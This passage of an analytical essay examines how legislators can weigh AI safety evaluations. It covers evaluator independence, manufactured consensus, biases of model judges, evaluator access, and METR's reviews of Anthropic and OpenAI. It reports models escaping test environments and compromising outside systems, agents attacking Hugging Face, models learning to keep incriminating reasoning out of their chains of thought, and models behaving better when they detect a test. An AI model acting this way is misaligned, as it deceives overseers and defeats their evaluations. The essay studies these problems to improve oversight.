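*The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) gives another reason not to treat all dependence as a fault. Experts who explain their reasoning to each other may rule out possibilities that neither could have ruled out alone. Suppose the second evaluator learns from the first how to recognise false alarms, and now passes every safe system the first passed but still only 30% of the unsafe ones among those. Two passes would then justify 91% confidence, slightly more than two independent passes would. Separation also does not guarantee quality. According to Wright, ten identical experts who decided separately would be like one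 person checking the same evidence ten times.

Levy is right that a novice cannot measure dependence precisely, but novices can detect some of the worst cases. Barnett suggests asking whether anyone could have predicted the agreement. A regulator with three reports on a new model can ask each evaluator whether it ran its own tests, who wrote the software, and whether it knew the others' verdicts before reaching its own. These questions have factual answers, and asking them is more practical for three reports than for the thousands of papers in climate science. The answers would show whether an evaluator passed the model by copying another's verdict. Levy's objection still holds for assumptions so common in the field that no evaluator thinks to mention them, because the answers would not reveal those.

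### What AI evaluators have in common

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could treat experts as independent until they had evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people in the same field are very often influenced by the same third parties. Such shared influence is especially likely in AI evaluation because the field is small.

Evaluators can share an error without communicating. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time. Even if everyone applies the method correctly, their unanimous verdict is only 90% reliable.

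A shared set of tests would limit AI evaluators in the same way. Suppose 20% of unsafe systems have a danger that the tests cannot detect. Every evaluator that relies on those tests will pass these systems. Even if a thousand such evaluators passed a system, and made no other mistakes, a regulator who started at even odds should be no more than 83% confident that it was safe. If another evaluator used different methods that caught 70% of the dangers the others missed and passed 90% of safe systems, its pass would raise that to 94%.

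Governments are making their methods for evaluating AI more alike. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union to build internationally recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. Common methods make results easier to compare and help teams find each other's mistakes. But if every member adopts the same flawed test, their results will agree and the flaw will go unnoticed.

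A report with ten institutes' names on it may also contain far fewer than ten evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the network's three published joint tests also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. They could have noticed a bad task or a mistranslation, but were less likely to notice a fault in how the leading institutes had set up the models.

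The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says the possible benefits of outside assessment include confirming a developer's evaluations and adding "robust methodological independence." If an evaluator repeats a developer's test and gets the same result, the public has a reason to think the developer reported the result honestly. But only an evaluator that designs a different test can show whether the original measured the right thing.

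Evaluators may also share their sources of information and money. If a developer leaves an embarrassing test out of an internal risk report, three evaluators who review that report will all miss the test. Many evaluators have relied on philanthropic grants, which Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund instead. That would make each evaluator less dependent on a single developer, but it could leave all of them dependent on whoever ran the fund.

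Some pressures affect nearly everyone in the field. If five evaluators all keep quiet about a problem because they fear losing access to future models, their silence will look like five separate judgements that the problem is minor.

### Manufactured agreement

A developer that wants several favourable reviews can commission more than it needs. Suppose it has an unsafe system and commissions ten confidential reviews from independent evaluators, each with a 30% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least three pass it is about 62%. If they do, the developer can publish three passes and keep the other reviews to itself.

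A reader who started at even odds would become 96% confident that the system was safe if they believed that these were the only three reviews. If they knew that the developer had commissioned ten and would have published any three passes, they should be only 62% confident, because an unsafe system would often pass at least three of the ten.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard that ranks models by asking people to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the leaderboard had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard measures what users like rather than safety, and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. But their proposal that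 every result be published permanently, so that nobody can withdraw a bad one, would suit safety reviews as well.

Selection can also produce false agreement when no one plans to deceive. Levy notes that researchers struggle to publish studies that find no effect, so reviews that combine published studies often overestimate effect sizes.

Counting signatures is even less informative, because the number of people who declined to sign is usually unknown. For example, we cannot tell from the climate petition that Anderson examined how many scientists saw it and threw it away. People can also sign a statement without checking it. A hundred signatures on a letter calling a model safe would add very little to one good report if the signatories had all relied on that report.

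### Manufactured disagreement

A developer that cannot get experts to agree with it can still try to make them look divided. Suppose Birch fails a model. If Birch is as accurate as the evaluators above, it fails 70% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a regulator who started at even odds should now be 88% confident that the model is unsafe. The developer then hires a firm that passes every model, and newspapers report that experts disagree.

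The hired firm would have passed the model whatever its faults, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1. The probability that the model is unsafe should therefore stay at 88%, not return to 50% as it would if one pass and one fail cancelled out. Even a pass from a second, independent evaluator as good as Birch would lower the probability only to 70%, because these evaluators pass unsafe systems more often than they fail safe ones.

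Organised campaigns go further than hiring one dissenter. Levy describes how people who spread doubt about climate science set up parallel institutions and prizes, so that dissenters seemed to have a scientific community behind them. A developer could similarly fund an institute whose staff already thought that fears about AI were exaggerated, and a campaign group could fund one whose staff were convinced that every new model was dangerous.

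Real disagreement among evaluators is also likely, because the field has few settled methods. A novice can look for signs that a dispute is manufactured, such as a second report that the developer commissioned only after the first went badly, or a critic who never names a result that would change their mind. Neither sign is conclusive. For example, a developer that received a mistaken report also has good reason to ask for another.

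### Separate reports and joint statements

Evaluators who agree on most points may want to issue a joint statement, which is shorter and carries more authority. Wright describes expert committees appointed in Norway and Sweden, whose reports often present a consensus and typically become a basis for legislation. Members can come under pressure to give way to their colleagues because a united report is thought to have more influence.

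A joint statement can also hide how far the evaluators agreed. Suppose three independent evaluators, as accurate as those above, announce only their majority verdict that a system is safe. A regulator who started at even odds should then be about 82% confident that it is safe. That confidence should rise to 96% if the regulator learns that all three passed the system, and fall to 56% if the regulator learns that one failed it.

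Separate reports also show why evaluators disagree. Ashdown and Birch might find the same 5% chance of a break-in and disagree only about whether that is acceptable, which is a question for the legislator. Or they might disagree only because they gave the model different amounts of time, which a further test could settle. If they instead negotiated a joint statement that the model posed "limited risk under the conditions tested", the legislator would not learn why they had disagreed.

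Developers may have a say in the wording too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that disagreements between a developer and an evaluator about which findings belong in a public summary could delay publication or exclude relevant context. The paper recommends that evaluators keep editorial control and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter.

If evaluators publish every difference, someone who wants to discredit them can quote their disputes out of context. To reduce this risk, each evaluator could submit a verdict before seeing the others', and then they could jointly list what they agree on, where they differ and which test might settle each difference. An evaluator that changed its verdict after discussing it with the others could publish both versions with its reasons, so that readers could see whether it had met a new argument or merely joined the majority.

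## Whether AI models can serve as trusted evaluators

A single test can produce thousands of conversations, and evaluators often have another model read them, as Petri's users do. If Ashdown had a model read its transcripts, a legislator who relies on Ashdown's report also relies on that model, perhaps without knowing it.

### How a model judges

An evaluator model receives written instructions, the question or task, one or more answers, and often a list of criteria called a rubric. It returns a score, a ranking or a choice of winner, sometimes with reasons. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) told eight models to judge as expert American physicians. Each model received 620 questions from practising doctors, with eight anonymous answers to each. It scored every answer on accuracy and four other criteria, then ranked the eight answers to each question from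 best to worst.

The simplest way to check a model's verdicts is to use questions with known answers, such as programming problems where someone can run the code. For other questions, researchers compare the verdicts with those of people, but the percentage of agreement can be misleading. Suppose experts consider 90 of 100 transcripts harmless. A judge that calls every transcript harmless agrees with them 90% of the time and detects nothing. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

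κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give 1.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 model judges. On a set of paired answers that human experts had compared, the judges matched 79% to 85% of the experts' choices, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement of about a third. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 85% agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. The percentages leave out pairs that the experts called ties, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

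On questions with objectively right answers, the judges differed much more. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.88 and Llama 3.3 70B only 0.28. Llama ranked fifth of the 21 judges on the experts' comparisons but 20th here. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model that judges one kind of question well will do so on another.

### Order, length and familiar writing

Some AI judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Researchers detect this by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the first and second positions almost equally often, while Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Qwen also gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still biased.

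*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger effect in four older families of open models. Reversing the order of the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, whereas picking winners at random would have changed it in only half. Evaluators can have a model judge each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, but then they don't learn which answer in those pairs was better.

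The evidence on whether AI judges favor longer answers is mixed. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, though longer answers may have been more complete. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, gives better evidence of bias. When people rated two answers as equal and the model did not, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. Norman and colleagues, however, found almost no correlation between length and verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that results may differ partly because the bias varies by judge. Three of its five judges favored padded answers, Claude slightly favored shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

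Models also tend to favour their own work. Each of Ansari and colleagues' eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, giving its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, compared with 4.7 from the other judges. The judges showed this bias even though the models' names were hidden, and revealing the names slightly reduced it, so anonymity is a poor safeguard.

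The preference extends to related models. Awuni and colleagues' judges never saw their own answers, but they gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from other families did. Their own family's writing was also easier for them to predict, word by word. When the researchers adjusted for this, the measured effect of family shrank by 61%, which suggests, but does not prove, that familiarity contributes to the preference.

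Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most of the apparent self-preference in earlier experiments came from uncertainty. A model that cannot solve a problem may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is correct. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The judges chose these answers nearly as often as their own, and uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference.

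Nobody can apply this control to the medical study yet, because the physicians have not finished reviewing the answers. A regulator would need different precautions for the two explanations. A judge from another developer would avoid self-preference, but would not help if the questions were too hard for that judge as well. Difficulty is a serious problem when the model under test is more capable than the judge.

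### Giving a weaker judge a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a strong model can help a weaker one judge solutions to problems. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the strong model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. The weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and both sets of arguments, then ruled the solution right or wrong. In the comparison setup, called consultancy, the judge got arguments only from the proposer.

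The study used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer could check, and scored the judges with macro-F1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share that the judge caught with the share of its "wrong" verdicts that were correct. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent figure for right solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything.

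| Strong model → judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
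| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, so the size of the benefit depends partly on wording. In the three pairings that improved, the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right solutions and 30% of wrong ones. If a critic cut the 30% to 20%, the likelihood ratio of an approval would rise from 3 to 4.5.

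Elasky and colleagues find that a critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings that did not improve, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so that advantage alone was not enough.

The judge must also check what the critic says. The last column of the table comes from the researchers' review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the successful pairings, the judges usually worked through the problem themselves, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped doing this when it had a critic, and summarised the disagreement instead.

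Almost all of the debate's benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. An evaluator could therefore save money by asking for one independent critique and skipping the rebuttals.

Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more. The critics could also give their own assessments, whereas in the debates that Carro and colleagues gave to model judges, with mixed results, one side always had to defend a false statement. Elasky and colleagues' results do not show that a judge would not be misled by a critic trying to get a dangerous model approved.

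### What a panel of models adds

Averaging the judgments of a panel of different models also reduces the effect of each model's bias toward its own output. In Ansari and colleagues' study, Sol cast one of eight votes, so its bias moved its own average rank by only about 0.4 places. But averaging cannot correct mistakes that the panel's members share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models share. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The right answer for each of 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli estimated how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel:

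effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, but Kohli calculated that independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Some items were ambiguous, so the models may have shared a defensible reading that most people rejected. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

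Choosing judges from different developers hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Studies of other tasks found similar patterns:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.
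- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three developers' models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.
- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared juries of models with single judges on seven sets of questions. No jury was clearly better than the most accurate single judge on any of them.

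Panels can still be useful despite these comparisons, because nobody can pick the best single judge without an answer key. Many of the models involved are also old, but newer models may not be more independent, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Disagreement within a panel of AI judges helps identify verdicts that are more likely to be wrong. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and 63.1% of the rest. An evaluator could send every split verdict to a person. It would also need people to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, because the judges can all make the same mistake.

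### Replacing your own judgement, or adding to it

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with their own opinion when an evaluator model is more reliable than they are. Linda Zagzebski has argued that people should let a recognised authority's judgement replace their own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls the version of this view that applies to machines "AI preemptionism" and rejects it.

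The main argument for preemptionism is that if a model is right more often than you are, overruling it or moving towards your own view will probably make your beliefs less accurate. Lange replies that a reliable model can still fail to account for something its user knows. Because the model is opaque and usually right, users may assume that its output already takes their reasons into account. A doctor who drops their own diagnosis in favour of an unexplained verdict also has no reasons left that could help them notice a mistake.

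Lange's alternative is to treat the model's verdict as one strong piece of evidence among the rest. Suppose that a model correctly judges 95% of transcripts and a human reviewer 70%, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right about 89% of the time (0.95 × 0.30 = 0.285, against 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035). The reviewer should therefore side with the model, as a preemptionist would, but with 89% confidence instead of 95%. When they agree, the reviewer should be 98% confident. A regulator who required 95% confidence before a release would therefore reach a different decision from a preemptionist when the model and reviewer disagree.

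On Lange's account, users should defer to a proven system by default but hold back in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has evidence that the system probably did not consider.

These conditions suit Birch's specialists better than the legislator. A specialist may know that a transcript leaves out a crucial log file. The legislator has no such evidence for the verdict to replace, so the two views give the same advice. The legislator also needs someone else to judge whether the system is biased or outside its field. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for deference, though some medical imaging systems come close.

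### Who evaluates the evaluator model

If one model checks another, someone has to check the first model too. If a third model does that, it also needs checking. Researchers rely on models in this way more often than a reader might expect. Kohli avoided a newer set of test questions because part of its answer key came from GPT-4o and Claude. In one experiment, Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge which news summaries were better.

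Forum AI, a company that builds evaluator models, tries to end the regress with human experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall et al., 2026) describes its method for judging how AI models report the news. Senior experts explained how they assessed particular answers, and the company turned their reasoning into written standards. Two other experts separately used the standards to label answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Engineers then adjusted a model until it reproduced the experts' labels, and tested it on examples they had held back.

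The two experts agreed well on what type of source an answer cited (0.83 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance). They agreed less on whether a state controlled the source (0.69) and whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72). The model's F1 scores against the experts' final labels were 0.81 for source type, 0.97 for state control and 0.86 for neutrality.

Forum AI also had two AI coding agents design judges without the experts' help. At spotting poor sources, the calibrated judge had a kappa of 0.79, while the agents' judges had 0.03 and 0.30. But the agents' judges were not given the experts' definition of a poor source, which included any commercial content. The comparison therefore shows that models do not reproduce Forum AI's standards unaided, but it does not show that those standards are right. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus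 is not the same as truth and that another panel might have set different standards.

Calibrating a model to expert judgments makes it about as trustworthy as those experts. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and its experts have had long practice with feedback. Doctors reading scans may meet that standard. Nobody has had long practice at recognising models that will escape human control, so a model calibrated to today's experts on that question would reproduce their guesses quickly and cheaply.

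Calibration can also save only a limited amount of human work when the judge is no more capable than the model it assesses. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Florian Dorner and others that no statistical correction for such a judge's bias can reduce the number of human-checked answers needed by more than half. An evaluator that would need experts to check 1,000 answers without the judge would still need them to check at least 500 with it.

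The regress can also end in facts that do not depend on expert opinion, such as whether a program runs. Elasky and colleagues could measure how well their judges performed only because a computer supplied the correct answers. Using such a judge on a question that nobody can check means assuming that its skill carries over, and Llama's fall from fifth place to 20th is a reason to doubt that assumption.

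### What to ask before relying on one

Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, argue that an accurate system can still give its users too little reason to rely on it. Among other things, it should make its limits clear and let people inspect and contest what it says. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, similarly ask for demonstrated competence and for claims that others can show to be false. The legislator could turn these principles into questions for Ashdown:

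- Who made the evaluator model, and does it belong to the same family as the model under test?
- How many cases known to be bad did it pass, and how closely did they resemble the cases in this report?
- Did people, a computer check or another model decide which of those cases were bad?
- If it compared answers, did its verdicts change when the order did?
- Who read the cases on which several judges disagreed, and a sample of those on which they agreed?
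- Can an outsider see the evidence for a verdict and challenge it?

Ashdown might reply that its evaluator model agrees with human reviewers 96% of the time. Suppose 200 of 10,000 transcripts show a model deceiving its users. The evaluator model could catch 100 of them, miss the other 100 and wrongly flag 300 honest transcripts. It would then agree with perfect reviewers on 96% of transcripts and still have a false-pass rate of 50%.

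To find this out, Ashdown would need people to read some of the 9,600 transcripts the model cleared. Only about 1% of those show deception, so a random sample of 300 would contain about three that do. Planting known cases of deception would be quicker, provided they were as hard to catch as real ones.

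## How much an evaluator is able to see

An evaluator model can judge only the transcripts somebody gives it, and human evaluators have the same limitation. Suppose Ashdown is honest, well funded and skilled enough to catch 90% of the dangers that show up in its tests. The developer lets it test only the public version of each model. In half of all unsafe systems, that version looks harmless because filters block the dangerous answers, although a determined attacker could get round them. Ashdown passes all of those systems and 10% of the other unsafe ones:

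false-pass rate = (0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 55%

If Ashdown also passes 95% of safe systems, its pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raises a regulator's confidence in a system's safety from 80% to 87%. If the same testers could remove the filters, and every danger then showed up, their false-pass rate would be 10% and a pass would raise the regulator's confidence from 80% to 97%. Ashdown's qualifications, funding and good faith are the same in both cases, so a novice who checked only those would miss the difference.

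Outsiders may not even know there is something to look for. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta with disclosing in 2026 that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. But nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

### What each kind of access can show

| What the evaluator can use | What it can establish | What it can still miss |
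|---|---|---|
| The public product | That the product does something dangerous | Abilities that filters or refusals conceal |
| The model without its filters, including its raw chain of thought | What the model can do when nothing holds it back | Anything the model notices or intends but does not write down |
| The model's internal workings | Signs that the model recognises a test or is deceiving the tester | Anything that present methods cannot read |
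| Company records and staff | How the developer trained and used the model, and whether its safety report matches its records | Whatever the records omit and the staff do not mention |

If Birch gets the public product to break into a network once, Birch has shown that the product can do this. But if the product refuses a thousand times, Birch can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, has learned to decline, or has a filter in front of it. An evaluator therefore needs much more access to show that a model is safe than to show that it is dangerous.

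A developer can give evaluators a version of the model with fewer safeguards and let them train it further on their own examples. If a version that cooperates fully still cannot break into a test network, inability becomes a much better explanation than deliberate failure. Evaluators may also get access to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can search these for patterns that accompany deception, then suppress a pattern and see whether the model behaves differently.

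An evaluator needs access to a company's records and staff to draw conclusions about the company itself or its unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace. He thinks that argument fails once the company's unreleased models are included.

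An evaluator can have one kind of access without another. For its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR saw internal data on unreleased models and interviewed staff, but it did not request or receive the chance to try those models itself. It could therefore report how fast the scores were rising, but not how the models would respond to its own tests.

Evaluators often get less than they need. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, limited information and short deadlines can make evaluations less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term, so a legislator who reads that an evaluator had appropriate access learns very little about what the evaluator could see.

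### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows what an outside reviewer can do with company documents and some access to staff. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. After reviewing the case for about two months, METR agreed that the risk was low.

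The public evidence included test results, observations of the models in use, and trials in which auditors looked for flaws that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted copy of its report, a review by an internal team, sample data from its tests, written answers and interviews.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that the company had not trained the model to conceal a relevant ability. METR published the list but could not publish the answers. To check them, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time of publication it had interviewed only one, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies.

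Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to keep incriminating reasoning out of its written working. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the original report could not have found this mistake. But a developer determined to mislead METR might well have succeeded, because METR depended on Anthropic to look into the matter and report honestly, and could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

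The redactions in 2025 were small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. METR compared the public and private versions and considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the public's interest outweighed the company's, and whether the missing material affected any disagreement. It found the redactions reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned computing power and the differences between the two models.

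In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with an unredacted copy. Its May review better shows what access can add. METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk from automated research, and that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

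That report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A report with no redactions can therefore withhold more than one with many, and it lacks the marks that would show readers where something is missing.

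A public version can also sound more certain than a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

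For the November assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that it gave METR more access than METR had expected. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. METR saw far more than it had in 2025, but the public could check a smaller share of the case because Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative.

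### Conclusions without their grounds

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to METR, an independent monitoring group. A reader can infer that the people who saw the confidential evidence found it persuasive and that Anthropic did not stop them from publishing their conclusion. Because the reader can't assess that evidence, how much this should count depends on how reliable METR is.

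Some of the evidence is public, however. METR compared the growth of Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks before and after October 2025, and estimated that the recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR's overall judgement was about 2, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. A reader who relied only on the public evidence would therefore still have grounds to think that progress had sped up, but less reason to settle on a figure near 2.

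On other questions, readers depend much more on METR. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and outsiders cannot see some of the evidence it used to weigh the alternatives. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. Readers can learn that METR found no clear bottleneck, but they cannot tell how easily it could have missed one.

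Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the case for acceleration is stronger than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, since METR called the withheld evidence the most informative. But METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain. A redaction is not a sign that the hidden material is especially alarming or reassuring.

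Redaction also makes the absence of criticism less informative. Suppose an evaluator publishes 100 conclusions with all its evidence, 20 are wrong, and other scientists expose half of the errors within a year. Of the 90 unrefuted conclusions, 10 are wrong, or about 11%. If the evaluator had to withhold the evidence and nobody could find the errors, all 100 would be unrefuted and 20% would be wrong. In this example, a novice who waited a year for objections would learn something from their absence only if the evidence had been published.

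According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on commercial grounds. Critics had expected this dispute. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, as saying that a developer that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had said that Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Lilian Edwards, a law professor, still expected redactions to be political and commercial decisions.

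Chiodo goes too far, because METR published conclusions that Anthropic had stated less strongly in public, and some information could help competitors or attackers. But as Edwards points out, a fact can be both commercially sensitive and embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell which led a company to remove it. Amodei's rule does not solve this problem. The evaluator's opinion of the redactions can help. In 2025 METR said they were justified, whereas in November it reported Anthropic's reasons without endorsing them and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

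### Six days at OpenAI

Outside evaluators investigating an incident also face the difficulty that they arrive after it and must reconstruct it from what the company kept. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face. They made three two-day visits to OpenAI between late July and mid-August, and published their report on 26 August.

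METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. The credits come to roughly $300 per transcript, not counting salaries. Few universities could pay these costs for one investigation. METR can do such work partly because donors committed about $71 million to it, according to its own announcement, in the six months to August.

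The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI invited the investigators back after they questioned how it had put the data together, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete. The extra visits improved the report. Until the last one, the investigators thought a word in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of one of the agents. If OpenAI had kept to the original plan, the investigators might have published that mistake.

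OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the company's response. The investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they had not seen before it was published. METR's report was therefore not a general endorsement of how OpenAI had handled the incident.

METR stated several other limits. Its data did not capture all of the agents' communication, and there was so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR also changed some emphasis and tone after comments from OpenAI. It admitted knowing, while drafting, that a harsh report might discourage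 companies from inviting investigators in, but it stood by its conclusions.

These admissions give readers reasons for caution that they would not have found in a less candid report. The report also shows that a developer can protect some secrets without hiding most of the evidence behind the conclusions. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise. Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks a careful reader should be able to interpret the report about as well as Cotra can, though METR did not publish its code or the instructions it gave its AI agents. Readers of the November assessment could not interpret it as well as the people who carried it out.

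### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Even complete records of a test may mislead an evaluator if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves better as a result. This ability to distinguish testing from ordinary use is called evaluation awareness. Running more tests won't solve this if the model recognizes those and behaves better in them too.

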